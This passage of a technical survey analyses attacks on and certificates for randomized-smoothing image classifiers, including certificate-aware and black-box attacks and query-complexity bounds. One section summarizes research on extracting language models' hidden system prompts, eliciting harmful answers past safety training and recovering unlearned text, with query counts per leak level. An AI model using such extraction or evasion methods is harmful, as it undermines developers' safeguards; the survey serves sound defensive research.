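1. **Changing the label.** The attacker computes the gradient of the gap between the top two vote shares and moves in the direction that closes it. Every point visited so far has a certified ball in which the label cannot change. A step that ends inside one of these balls is wasted, so the attacker steps just beyond them all, by a margin of 1% to 10%. Fixed minimum and maximum step lengths also apply.
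2. **Shortening the perturbation.** Once the label has changed, the new point has a certified ball of its own, in which the wrong label cannot change. The attacker moves back towards x by slightly less than that radius, computes a new certificate and repeats.

Suppose the boundary is flat and 0.58 from x, and the gradient's alignment with the attack direction is 0.9. With a margin of 5%, the first step is 0.61 long and brings the attacker 0.55 closer to the boundary. That leaves 0.03, and a second step of the minimum length, 0.04, is enough to cross the boundary.

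For the second stage, suppose instead that a longer step took the attacker to a point 1.0 from x in the same direction. That point is 0.32 past the boundary, so its certified radius is 0.32. Moving back by 95% of this radius shortens the perturbation to 0.70. The next two moves shorten it to 0.65 and then almost to 0.64, which is R/C. It can't get shorter than that, because the attacker only moves along the line to x and never corrects the direction. The attack uses the certificate to set the length of each step and the gradient to choose the direction.

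Cullen and colleagues also require the final point to have a certified radius above zero for the wrong label. A point exactly on the boundary would have a radius of zero, and they expect a deployed system to flag it for inspection.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

They attacked smoothed ResNet-18 networks and compared their attack with several others. The closest competitor was projected gradient descent (PGD) with a fixed step length. The lengths and gaps in the table are medians over successful attacks only. The gap is the perturbation's length minus R.

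| Classifier | Attack | Success rate | Length | Gap above R | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | Certificate-aware | 91% | 0.83 | 56% | 0.5 s |
| | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 72% | 2.2 s |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | Certificate-aware | 96% | 1.26 | 56% | 0.9 s |
| | PGD | 99% | 1.46 | 77% | 2.2 s |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | Certificate-aware | 63% | 1.14 | 127% | 4.5 s |
| | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 211% | 51 s |
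| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | Certificate-aware | 52% | 1.43 | 157% | 5.2 s |
| | PGD | 91% | 3.42 | 188% | 50 s |

On CIFAR-10, the two attacks succeeded about equally often, but the certificate-aware attack found perturbations 10% to 14% shorter and took less than half the time.

The ImageNet comparison is harder to interpret. The certificate-aware perturbations were about half as long as PGD's, but the attack failed on far more images, probably the harder ones. At σ = 1.0 it succeeded on only 52%, so if we count each failure as a very long perturbation, its median over all images is close to its longest successful perturbation, while PGD's median barely changes. Comparing each perturbation with its own R partly corrects for difficulty, and by that measure the advantage at σ = 1.0 shrinks to 157% against 188% for PGD.

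For each attack, Cullen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the smallest gap above R among those with a success rate over 90%. If no settings reached 90%, they chose those with the highest success rate. None of the settings they tried for their own attack came near 90% on ImageNet. They found that the maximum step length influenced success the most, and they suggest exploring it further. Because PGD was slow, they tuned it on 50 ImageNet images, compared with 500 for their own attack.

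The other attacks did much worse. The Carlini–Wagner attack is designed to find short perturbations, yet its perturbations on ImageNet had a median length over 32 at both noise levels. This suggests that the attacks' settings did not suit smoothed classifiers, so PGD is the only informative comparison.

These results also give a newer estimate of how tight the certificates are. The distance to the nearest label change must lie between R and the length of the shortest successful perturbation. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, half of the successful attacks were within 1.56R, so for nearly half of all the images tested, no better certificate could exceed R by more than 56%. On ImageNet at the same σ, the attack succeeded on 63% of images, and half of those successes, or about 32% of all images, were within 2.27R. The 2019 attack succeeded within 2R on 53% of images. The two figures aren't directly comparable,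 because the networks and noise levels differed and only the later attack required the wrong label to be certified. But the later experiment gives no reason to think that ImageNet certificates are tighter than the 2019 test suggested.

### How much the certificate contributes

Cullen and colleagues go too far when they write that the security that certificates provide is "illusory" if the attacker knows or can reconstruct the certificate. The perturbations they compare with the certified radius R are longer than R, as the theorem requires, and they stress that the attack does not break any individual certificate.

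The experiments also give the attacker gradients, each of which can replace many hundreds of label queries. PGD uses gradients too, so comparing the two attacks better measures what the certificate adds.

Even that difference may overstate the value of the certificate, because PGD as they define it has no second stage that shortens the perturbation. An attacker could add one without certificates by running a binary search on the line back to x, as HopSkipJump does. In the example above, seven labels would locate the crossing to within 0.01. The certificate-aware attack reaches it with about three certificates, each of which takes many votes. A comparison with PGD followed by such a search would separate the value of the certificate from the value of moving back toward x.

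The advantage also depends on the classifier. When the CIFAR-10 test was repeated on networks trained with MACER, a method meant to enlarge certified radii, PGD succeeded more often than the certificate-aware attack, and its perturbations were closer in length to R. The success rates were 95% for PGD and 77% for the certificate-aware attack at σ = 0.5, and 98% and 59% at σ = 1.0. However, these networks' certified radii were about a tenth of those in the main experiments, so the attacks' perturbations were more than 20 times as long as R. The test is therefore weak evidence about classifiers with useful certificates.

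An attacker with the weights can compute R at any point, so they don't need anyone to publish it. The experiments therefore show that certificates can help an attacker who computes them, but don't measure what an attacker without the weights gains when a service starts to return radii.

### Strong certificates for wrong labels

A large certified radius guarantees that a label is stable, but a user might easily assume that the label is also correct. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed how an attacker can exploit that mistake. Its Shadow Attack looks for an image that a person would still recognise but that the smoothed classifier mislabels with a large certified radius.

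Such a perturbation must be longer than one that only changes the label. If x has radius R for A and the attacked image has radius R′ for B, the two certified balls cannot overlap, because any point in both would have two labels. The images must therefore be at least R + R′ apart. In the worked example, an attacker who wants the wrong label to have the same radius as the right one must move x by at least 1.16.

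Length alone doesn't determine whether a person notices a change. Spread evenly over an ImageNet-size image, a perturbation of 1.16 moves each value by less than one grey level. Perturbations much longer than this can also be hard to notice if they resemble a change in lighting. The Shadow Attack therefore drops the limit on length and penalises three other properties:

- large average changes in any colour channel;
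- large differences between the changes to neighbouring pixels, which would look like noise or hard edges;
- different changes to red, green and blue at the same pixel, which would alter the colour.

Within these penalties, the attack follows the gradient to make the chosen wrong label as likely as possible on 400 noisy copies of the image. This increases the wrong label's share of the votes and therefore its certified radius. On CIFAR-10, Ghiasi and colleagues tried every wrong label for each image and kept the best result. On ImageNet, they tried only ten because each image has 999 wrong labels.

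The attack found an image that the smoothed classifier mislabelled for every test image on which the classifier did not abstain. A stricter version, required to change all three colours by the same amount, succeeded on 98.5%. The table gives the average certified radii.

| Classifier | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
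| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues say in summary that the attacked images had larger radii on average than natural ones. That is true on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet at the two higher noise levels, where the attacked images' radii were almost 40% smaller. The researchers tried only ten wrong labels on ImageNet, which may explain some of the difference. On CIFAR-10, a defender who rejected images with small radii would reject more natural images than attacked ones.

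Ghiasi and colleagues point out that the certificates are still correct. A radius of 0.65 around an attacked image guarantees that every image within that distance gets the same wrong label, and the original photograph is further away than that.

### Certifying that an attack will succeed

An attacker who sees only labels can compute certificates too, by adding their own noise. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this to guarantee an attack's success rate in advance. The attacker looks for a centre point x′ around which most noisy copies get a wrong label, rather than for a single adversarial image. Any new noisy copy of x′ is then likely to work, even though the attacker has never tested it on the system.

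The attack estimates how likely a noisy copy of x′ is to be misclassified, using the method CERTIFY uses to estimate p_A. The attacker queries noisy copies of x′, counts the wrong labels and computes a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the probability of a wrong label. If the bound is at least a chosen threshold p, the attacker has a certificate that a fresh noisy copy will be misclassified with probability at least p, subject to the bound's small error rate.

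The first centre point usually lies far from x, so the attacker then moves it closer. By the same Neyman–Pearson argument that proves the smoothing theorem, the success probability stays at or above p as long as the centre moves no further than

β(Φ⁻¹(p_adv) − Φ⁻¹(p)),

where β is the attacker's probe noise and p_adv is the lower bound at the current centre. With β = 0.25, a bound of 99% and a threshold of 90%, the centre can safely move by 0.26. With a threshold of 50% it can move by 0.58, and the formula becomes the one for the certified radius. After each move the attacker queries new noisy copies and repeats the process. This is the second stage of the certificate-aware attack without gradients or published radii.

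The noisy copies that fail also give information about the boundary. The attacker looks for a direction that points towards x but is perpendicular to the lines joining the failed copies to the centre, so that the centre moves along the boundary. In high dimension, requiring the direction to be perpendicular probably has little effect, since any direction is almost perpendicular to a random noise vector.

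Hong and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet against a defence that adds noise of 0.02 to each query and takes no vote. Their attacker used noise of 0.025, 50 queries per estimate and a success threshold of only 10%. One version, which used a separate pretrained network to choose the centre, needed an average of 154 queries and reduced the classifier's accuracy from 67% to 1.7%. HopSkipJump reduced it only to 55.7%, with perturbations of similar length (14.3, compared with 14.0). The defender's noise barely hinders this attack because it adds to the attacker's own noise, and the attacker's success counts already include its effect.

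### The claim that smoothing certifies at most 12.8%

Hong and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images (σ = 0.25), as is usual for randomized smoothing. For 87.2% of test images, they found a centre around which the network mislabelled at least 90% of noisy copies. They conclude, without having run CERTIFY, that the certified accuracy of randomized smoothing at σ = 0.25 is at most the remaining 12.8%.

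The conclusion is wrong because certified accuracy always refers to a radius. The perturbations had an average length of 16.07, and even the centres were 11.84 from the original images. CERTIFY's maximum radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.95, so the average perturbation was about 17 times that long. The perturbations changed a typical colour value by about 74 grey levels, which is easy to see.

With the same σ, Cohen and colleagues had certified 61% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.25, 42% at 0.5, 25% at 0.75 and none at 1.0. A successful attack at a distance of 16 does not contradict any of these figures. To contradict the 61%, an attack would have to change the smoothed classifier's label within 0.25 of images that CERTIFY had certified at that radius, more often than CERTIFY's error rate allows.

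The argument would still fail with less noise. At the attack's usual noise of 0.025, the noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 1.4, which exceeds 0.95. An attack that adds noise to every pixel will therefore nearly always be outside the certified ball, whatever its success rate.

The same experiment gives some evidence in favour of training on noisy images. Against an ordinary network, the centres were 2.34 from the original images and the attack needed about 14 rounds of noisy queries. Against the network trained with noise of 0.25, the distance was 11.84 and the attack needed 34 rounds.

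### Whether to publish radii

Cullen and colleagues advise operators to release only labels and to keep both radii and vote shares secret. Hiding the radius alone would achieve nothing, since anyone who knows σ can calculate the radius from the vote shares. Hiding σ as well may not be enough, because in some of their tests the attack still found shorter perturbations when the attacker's guess at σ was 50% too high. They left testing this advice to future work.

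The flat-boundary calculations suggest that withholding exact radii helps, but not greatly. At ImageNet size, an attacker without them needs 79,000 queries instead of 38,000 to reach C = 0.5, and about eight times as many to reach C = 0.9. The attacker also has to find the boundary first. But they can still compute their own certificates from labels, as Hong and colleagues did, using 50 to 1,000 queries for each. Withholding the radii makes no difference if the attacker has the weights.

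Withholding radii also deprives users of useful information. Suppose a user receives an image that someone may have altered, and knows that any alteration is shorter than 0.5. If the image's certified radius is at least 0.5, the user can conclude that the original had the same label, which the label alone wouldn't show. The Shadow Attack gets around this only by altering the image by more than the limit. The radius is therefore useful to people who have good grounds for assuming a limit, but misleading to those who treat it as a confidence score.

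An operator could compromise by returning the label and a yes-or-no answer to whether the radius is at least 0.5. This gives the user what they need and hides the exact distance, but the answer changes wherever R equals 0.5, which creates a second boundary for the attacker to probe. In the worked example, this boundary runs parallel to the decision boundary and is only 0.08 from x. The attacker can average yes-or-no answers around it just as they would average labels at the decision boundary. This takes about as many queries and doesn't require an image with a different label to start from. Rounding the radius to two decimal places protects less, since it adds an error of only about 0.003, the same size as the existing sampling error.

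For a public service that keeps its weights secret, the yes-or-no answer seems the best of these options if users have a known limit to check against. Otherwise, there is little reason to return more than the label. Either way, the operator can publish certified accuracy over a test set, because an average over many images reveals almost nothing about the boundary near any one of them.

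## How many queries an attacker must make

The query counts so far are for particular attacks, and a better attack might need fewer queries. A lower bound on the number of queries would apply to every possible attack.

### Query complexity

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) defines such a limit. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the correct label of every input and the algorithm that trained the classifier, but not the training sample or the algorithm's random choices. The attacker may make q yes/no queries to the classifier, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers, and must then commit to a rule that moves every possible input by at most a fixed length.

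The damage is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong after the rule has moved them. The query complexity is the smallest q that lets some attacker do at least half of the greatest possible damage, for at least 99% of training samples. If an attacker who knew the classifier exactly could make it fail on 40% of images, the query-limited attacker must find a rule that makes it fail on at least 20%.

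The attacks described so far each work on one image. Under this definition, the attacker must instead use one round of queries for all images, for example by training a copy of the classifier on the answers and then attacking the copy.

### The entropy bound

Training on a random sample produces a random classifier. Let P be the largest share of these classifiers on which any single rule succeeds, and let κ be the failure probability that the attacker accepts. Głuch and Urbanke prove that

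q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/P).

The proof treats the attack as a tree of queries. Each answer selects one of two branches, so q queries lead to at most 2^q endings, and each ending has one rule. The proof then bounds the entropy of the ending, but counting the endings gives the same result. Each rule succeeds on at most a share P of the classifiers, so all the rules together cover at most a share 2^q · P, which must be at least the required success rate, 1 − κ. If no rule works on more than one classifier in a million, an attacker needs at least 20 queries to succeed 99% of the time.

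The bound is high when training can produce many different boundaries. Głuch and Urbanke show this with two classes that lie on parallel line segments. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example, so its boundary has a separate random shape near each example. An attacker who wants to do nearly the greatest possible damage needs a number of queries proportional to the number of examples. If the classifier instead separates the segments with a straight line, the attacker can locate that line with two binary searches, regardless of the number of examples.

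They also connect the bound to accuracy. Suppose the greatest possible damage is at least η and, for any given input within the attacker's reach, training has probability at most p of producing a classifier that misclassifies it. The attacker then needs at least log₂(η/(3p)) queries. With η = 0.5 and p = 0.01, that is about four, and halving p adds only one more. Also, p is probably well above the ordinary error rate, because the attacker can reach inputs much closer to the boundary than typical test images.

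### A single spherical cap

Głuch and Urbanke's main high-dimensional example has one class on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3. Suppose the classifier's only mistakes form a cap that covers 1% of the inner sphere and points in a random direction. When the dimension d is high, each coordinate of a random point on this sphere is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√d, so the cap begins about 2.33/√d from the centre. This is the flat boundary from the worked example, with 1/√d in place of σ. The attacker may move each point by 2.33/√d, which is enough to push half of the sphere into the cap if they know the cap's direction.

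The attacker in Głuch and Urbanke's paper finds the direction by querying random points on both spheres and averaging those the classifier gets wrong, then pushes every point along that average. Głuch and Urbanke prove that a number of queries proportional to d is enough to do half of the greatest possible damage. Doing that much damage requires an alignment of about 0.71. By the alignment formula, this takes about 14d queries on the inner sphere, because only 1% of them find an error. An attacker who first locates the edge of the cap and queries points there needs only about 1.6d.

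The lower bound is also proportional to d, but it applies to an attacker who wants to do nearly the greatest possible damage. If a rule does that much damage for one cap, it can't do so for any cap whose direction is between 88.2° and 91.8° from the first, because some points could reach either cap but not both at once, and the rule can move each point to only one place. Nearly all directions fall within that band, so P is exponentially small in d. The constant is tiny, so at ImageNet size (d = 150,528) this argument guarantees only that the attacker needs at least about 110 queries.

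A more direct count gives a much better bound, which also applies to attacks that do only half of the greatest damage. To do that much damage, a rule must move at least 0.7% of the sphere's points with an alignment of 0.7 or more to the cap's direction. For any one point, only about (1 − 0.7²)^(d/2) of all cap directions align that closely with the rule's move. Averaged over the points, this means the rule can succeed for only a similarly small share of caps. The entropy bound then gives a minimum of about d/2 queries, or 73,000 at ImageNet size. For a single cap, on the order of d queries are both necessary and sufficient.

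Real classifiers make more complicated mistakes. Głuch and Urbanke wanted to cover quadratic neural networks, whose boundary on this task is an ellipsoid, and used sets of k smaller caps as a simplified model. They derived a lower bound of order d queries if the caps point in independent directions, and of order d/k if their relative positions follow some other pattern. Both bounds depend on the unproved "cap conjecture" that even slight success against one small cap takes on the order of d queries. They also conjectured that the networks' real error sets are at least as hard to attack as the caps.

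### How many bits a direction takes

The same counting works for an attacker who wants the attack direction at one image. Cohen and colleagues note that the region that the votes at x prove safe is exactly a ball, so a certificate guarantees the same distance in every direction. If the attacker knows nothing else, every direction is equally likely to be the attack direction.

About (1 − C²)^(d/2) of all directions have an alignment of at least C with a given one. Naming a random direction to that accuracy therefore takes about

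(d/2) · log₂(1/(1 − C²)) bits.

For C = 0.5 at ImageNet size, this is 75,264 × 0.415, or about 31,000 bits. Each yes/no answer carries at most one bit, so any attack needs at least about 31,000 answers to reach C = 0.5 reliably, compared with 79,000 for averaging.

Researchers who compress vectors also need to describe a direction in few bits. *Uniform Distribution on (n−1)-Sphere* (2024) shows that for a small squared error D, a random direction takes about ((d − 1)/2) · log₂(1/D) bits. An estimate with alignment C has D = 1 − C² when scaled to minimize squared error. *TurboQuant* (2025), a paper on a compression method, used a bound with d in place of d − 1. *Block-Sphere Vector Quantization* (2026) corrects the factor to d − 1 because a unit vector has only d − 1 free dimensions. For C = 0.5, the correction lowers the bound by about a fifth of a bit.

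| Alignment (d = 150,528) | Lower bound on yes/no answers | Averaging at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,100 | 2,400 |
| 0.5 | 31,000 | 79,000 |
| 0.9 | 180,000 | 1.0 million |
| 0.99 | 430,000 | 12 million |

An attacker can close part of the gap by probing in perpendicular directions. At a point exactly on a flat boundary, each answer then gives the sign of one component of the attack direction. Reaching C = 0.5 this way takes 59,000 answers. All 150,528 signs give C = 0.80, which would take 414,000 answers with averaging.

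For alignments close to 1, choosing each query based on earlier answers works much better than averaging. The attacker steps forward along one coordinate and back along another to learn which of the two components is larger after scaling, then finds their ratio by binary search. Reaching an alignment above 0.999 this way takes about eleven reliable answers per coordinate, or 1.7 million in all, while averaging takes 118 million. This method doesn't work on a smoothed classifier, because the last steps of each search end so close to the boundary that the votes split almost evenly.

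With q yes/no answers, an attacker can expect an alignment of at most about √(1 − 4^(−q/d)). At ImageNet size, this limit is 0.14 for 2,000 queries and 0.41 for 20,000. On a flat boundary with a random direction, the attacker's step would therefore be at least 7.4R long with 2,000 queries and 2.4R with 20,000.

### What prior knowledge of images saves

Real attack directions are not completely random. For a random direction at ImageNet size, the expected alignment after 100 yes/no answers cannot exceed 0.03 with any method. Li and colleagues reported about 0.06 using probes from chosen subspaces, so those subspaces must have contained information about the direction before the first query.

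Suppose an attacker computes a gradient on a network of their own, and it has alignment ρ with the true attack direction. If the rest of the direction is still random, the number of bits they need falls to

(d/2) · log₂((1 − ρ²)/(1 − C²)).

For C = 0.5, a guess with ρ = 0.3 reduces the 31,000 bits to 21,000, and a guess with ρ = 0.5 reduces them to zero.

A subspace similarly reduces the number of bits needed. If a sixteenth of the dimensions hold half of the gradient's length, reaching C = 0.4 takes about 6,900 bits instead of 18,900. In Głuch and Urbanke's terms, prior knowledge lowers the entropy and raises P. Their theorem takes the spread of possible boundaries as given, so the saving for photographs depends on how predictable image classifiers' gradients are.

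### A universal defence and its weak guarantee

A defender can raise the entropy on purpose. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, had already proposed a way to do this for any classifier. Their method builds on randomized smoothing but replaces the Gaussian noise with a secret random partition of the input space into cells. To label an input, the defender runs the base classifier on data points from the same cell and returns the majority label.

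Let ε be the distance between the two classes. If no cell is wider than ε, no cell mixes the classes, and the error rate at most doubles. By contrast, Głuch and Urbanke construct a task on which Gaussian smoothing multiplies the error rate by a factor exponential in d.

Nearby inputs usually share a cell and so get the same label. Two points a distance t apart fall into different cells with probability at most a constant times t√d/ε. The defender draws a new partition after every query, so earlier answers don't reveal the current one. If the defender keeps each partition for k queries, the bound on the attacker's chance of success becomes k times as large.

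Głuch and Urbanke later restated this result as a lower bound on query complexity. Against perturbations of length up to ε′, the attacker needs a number of queries of at least the order of

ε/(√d · ε′).

This bound guarantees almost nothing for perturbations of ordinary size. With pixel values from 0 to 1, no two images are more than √d apart, so the bound can't exceed about 1/ε′. For a perturbation of 0.58, it guarantees fewer than two queries. It could guarantee 1,000 queries only for perturbations up to about 0.001. The theorem doesn't specify its constant factor, so these figures show only the scale.

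Głuch and Urbanke hope for a general defence that would make the number of queries an attacker needs grow exponentially with d. A smoothed classifier with a flat boundary can't do this, because an attacker can find the direction by averaging over a number of queries proportional to d.

### Bits per query for language models

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, apply similar reasoning to language models. Their attacker wants to learn a target T, such as a hidden system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or whether a request will get past the safety training. Each query returns a signal Z. They measure the leak by the mutual information I between Z and T, which is the average number of bits that one reveals about the other. Their theorem states that an attacker who accepts a failure probability κ needs at least

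log₂(1/κ)/I

queries, where I is the largest leak that any single query can produce.

The experiments covered seven models and three kinds of attack: extracting system prompts, obtaining harmful answers, and recovering text that developers had tried to make the model forget. The attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with logits (the model's numerical scores for possible next words), the answer with written reasoning, or all three. Attacks took about a thousand queries with the answer alone, about a hundred with logits, and a few dozen with the reasoning.

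For attacks that adapted to earlier replies, the number of queries was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leak. On logarithmic scales, the slopes ranged from −0.97 to −1.03, where a slope of −1 means that doubling the leak halves the queries. For attacks that only paraphrased a fixed request, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, so a larger leak hardly helped.

The theorem can't hold as stated for a yes/no target. If one answer reveals T with certainty, I is one bit and a single query is enough, but the formula requires seven for a failure rate of 1%. The attacker only has to remove their uncertainty about T, which is at most one bit for a yes/no question. It is also unclear what the measured leak means for harmful answers, because Kaneko and Baldwin counted an attack as successful if a safety classifier flagged the reply, and the text of the reply already determines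 whether it is flagged.

Their version for a target with K possible values is sounder:

N ≥ ((1 − κ) · log₂K − 1)/I,

where N is the number of queries. In the conference version, Kaneko and Baldwin state that this form assumes independent, identically distributed signals once T is fixed. An attacker who adapts their queries breaks that assumption, but the bound survives if I again stands for the largest leak from any query.

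### Bits per answer from a smoothed classifier

Dividing the bits needed by the bits per answer also works for attack directions. Reaching C = 0.5 at ImageNet size takes about 31,000 bits, and the flat-boundary model gives how many bits each answer can carry. In the table, the attacker uses random Gaussian probes.

| Probes and answers | Most bits per answer | Lower bound on answers | Averaging |
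|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable labels at the boundary | 1 | 31,000 | 79,000 |
| Single votes at the boundary, β = σ | 0.28 | 112,000 | 158,000 |
| Single votes at the boundary, β = σ/10 | 0.0046 | 6.8 million | 8.0 million |
| Reliable labels around x, 1% of them B | 0.081 | 390,000 | 0.7 million |

When the defender's noise is ten times the attacker's, averaging comes within about 20% of the limit. Processing the same votes differently couldn't save many more queries, so to save substantially more, the attacker would have to use larger probes or prior knowledge.

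The same bit count applies to certified radii if they contain sampling error. A radius from 100,000 votes, measured after a step of length 1 from x, carries about 0.4 bits of information about the direction, which is less than a reliable label at the boundary does. For exact radii, the bit count gives no useful limit, because an exact number can hold any number of bits.

The measured query counts don't apply to smoothed classifiers, because they depend on particular language models and prompts, and those attacks have no equivalent of d. Randomness can also have a different effect. Kaneko and Baldwin found that making a model's replies more random increased the leak and reduced the number of queries. The noise in a smoothed classifier's single votes also helps the attacker around x, but hinders them at the boundary.

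*How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, MBZUAI, suggests that operators treat bits per query multiplied by queries per hour as a budget. A limit of 1,000 label queries per user per day would keep a single attacker below C = 0.5 at any one ImageNet-size image for at least 31 days, if the boundary is flat and the attacker has no prior knowledge. Ten cooperating accounts would cut the time to just over three days.

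## How defenders use the same information to certify more

An attacker who averages votes uses each vote's label and the noise vector that produced it. CERTIFY has both but only counts the labels. This count is consistent with a flat boundary facing in any direction, so the certificate has to hold even if the attacker moves straight toward one. A defender who also uses the noise vectors can often rule out that boundary and certify a larger region, without changing the classifier or its answers.

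### What the gradient rules out

The gradient of p_A has its maximum length, φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A))/σ, when the boundary is flat. If the defender measures a shorter length G, the boundary isn't flat and the standard certificate is smaller than it could be.

Two groups independently worked out the new worst case: Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, and Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*. It is a slab. The base classifier answers A between two parallel planes and B outside them. If one plane lies t standard deviations in front of x and the other u standard deviations behind it, the votes and the gradient fix both distances:

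Φ(t) + Φ(u) − 1 = p_A and φ(t) − φ(u) = σG.

The certified radius r is the forward step that reduces A's share to one half:

Φ(t − r/σ) + Φ(u + r/σ) − 1 = ½.

With the steepest possible gradient, the rear plane is infinitely far away and r is the standard radius. As G falls, the rear plane moves closer and accounts for some of the votes for B, so the front plane moves farther from x. At G = 0, the two planes are equally far from x. The table gives the resulting radii for σ = 0.25.

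| Votes for A | Standard radius | Radius if the gradient is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 99.9% | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The first row applies to the centre of Cohen and colleagues' narrow strip. The gradient there is zero, so the new certificate is almost three times as large, though the smoothed label never changes.

In the worked example, where A has 99% of the votes, using the gradient can add at most 11% to the certified radius, and a gradient of half the maximum length adds about 4%. The gain is small because, even when the gradient is zero, the votes for B can all come from two opposite sides of x. Each side then has half of B's 1% share, and a plane that cuts off 0.5% of the votes is only slightly farther from x than one that cuts off 1%. Levine and colleagues proved that nobody can get a larger radius from p_A and G alone, and call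 this a "fundamental negative result".

### A region with a long side

The defender learns more from the gradient's direction than from its length. Mohapatra and colleagues showed that the region certified from both is convex and symmetric around the gradient. It extends least in the direction where p_A falls fastest, reaching only the radius r above, and most in the opposite direction.

If the gradient is as steep as possible, only one base classifier fits, and the certified region is everything on x's side of that classifier's flat boundary. In the worked example, the safe distance stays at 0.58 in the attack direction but rises to about 225 in a random direction with the typical alignment.

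This information helps most against attackers who are restricted in what they can change. Suppose an attacker may change only the red values, and red accounts for a third of the attack direction's squared length. Their shortest successful step is then √3 times as long, about 1.0. The effect is larger in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. An attacker limited in this norm should change only the most sensitive value. For a randomly oriented flat boundary at ImageNet size, that change would have to be nearly 50, whereas the standard certificate guarantees only 0.58. In the ℓ∞ norm, the certified radius for the same boundary grows by only about a quarter.

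### Measuring the gradient with confidence

The defender can estimate the gradient by averaging, as the attacker does. But a certificate needs a bound that holds with high probability, and the number of votes needed to bound the whole gradient vector grows in proportion to the input dimension d. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that this takes 10 billion votes for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image.

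The ℓ2 radius needs only the gradient's length, which takes far fewer votes to estimate. The squared length of the average would not work as an estimate, because the random sideways components all add to it. In the worked example, with votes coded as ±½ and noise measured in units of σ, the squared signal is at most 0.0007, while the sideways components still add about 0.03 after 1.25 million votes.

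Mohapatra and colleagues instead split the votes into two batches, average each one separately and take the dot product of the two averages. The signal is the same in both batches, while the errors are independent and tend to cancel. With 625,000 votes in each batch, the typical error falls to about 0.00016. The number of votes needed now grows with √d. Levine and colleagues' method pairs up individual votes, and the number it needs still grows with d. Their example for 7 × 7 images used 100 million votes. They also write that a lower bound on the gradient's length is enough for a certificate, but a valid certificate needs an upper bound, because a longer gradient means a smaller radius.

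A typical error of 0.00016 would be small enough to be useful, but the guarantee must allow for a larger error. At an error level of 0.001, Mohapatra and colleagues' formula requires a margin of about 0.0012, more than the 0.0007 a flat boundary would produce. So in the worked example, 1.25 million votes could not rule out a flat boundary even if the true gradient were zero. By the same formula, the method starts to help only when A's share is below about 98%.

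### The measured gains

Mohapatra and colleagues tested their certificate on Cohen and colleagues' networks, with 200,000 votes per CIFAR-10 image and 1.25 million per ImageNet image. As the calculation suggests, the ℓ2 radius grew only marginally. Certified accuracy improved significantly in the ℓ1 norm and for changes to the red channel alone, though smoothing with uniform noise still gives better ℓ1 certificates. The ℓ∞ certificate requires the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and the number of votes needed to estimate that sum still grows with d. The ℓ∞ certificate improved only slightly, even with 4 million votes per CIFAR-10 image.

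Levine and colleagues also proposed a variant of Gaussian smoothing whose sampling cost does not depend explicitly on the input dimension d. It again improved certificates marginally on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

In principle, the defender could also use second and higher derivatives. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that all the derivatives of p_A at x together determine p_A everywhere, and therefore the true distance to the boundary. The known limits on ℓ∞ certificates don't apply to a defender with that much information. But collecting it for a large image seems infeasible, since the second derivatives alone fill a d × d matrix.

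### Why curvature and dimension widen the gap

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* studies how much the standard certificate can underestimate a classifier's true robustness. It replaces Gaussian noise with uniform noise over a ball of radius r. The B region is either a cone with its tip at x or a wedge between two flat pieces of boundary. For both shapes, the paper proves that the certificate is exact when the region is wide enough and gets steadily worse as the region narrows.

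Suppose the cone is as thin as a needle and an attacker moves x by a tenth of r. A keeps practically all of the votes, but the certificate can't show this. The votes at x give no information about points outside the original ball, so the certificate must count all of those points as B. It therefore guarantees A only the share of the new ball that overlaps the old one, which is 92.5% in three dimensions but 0.6% for a CIFAR-10 image.

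The comparison keeps r fixed as d grows, so the noise per coordinate shrinks. Gaussian smoothing keeps that noise fixed, and a needle-thin B region would cause no gap because p_A would be 1 and the ideal radius would be infinite.

The gap can still grow with dimension under Gaussian noise for a different shape. In the earlier case of a sphere centred on x, with A inside and 1% of noisy copies outside, the standard radius is 0.58 in any dimension. The smoothed label changes at a distance of 0.76 for d = 3, 3.4 for a CIFAR-10 image and 8.9 for an ImageNet-sized one. At ImageNet size the sphere is almost flat in any one direction, but its slight curvature adds up over 150,527 sideways directions. The gradient is zero here, and using it raises the certificate only to 0.64.

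To see whether real networks have such gaps, the paper tested three CIFAR-10 networks that Yang and colleagues had trained with uniform noise. If the certificate is exact at an image, A's share must fall when the noise ball grows. The share rose instead for nearly half of the correctly classified images. This evidence is limited because, where the two shares are almost equal, sampling error alone would make the share in the larger ball come out higher about half the time. A rise also doesn't show how large the gap is.

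### Votes at more than one noise level

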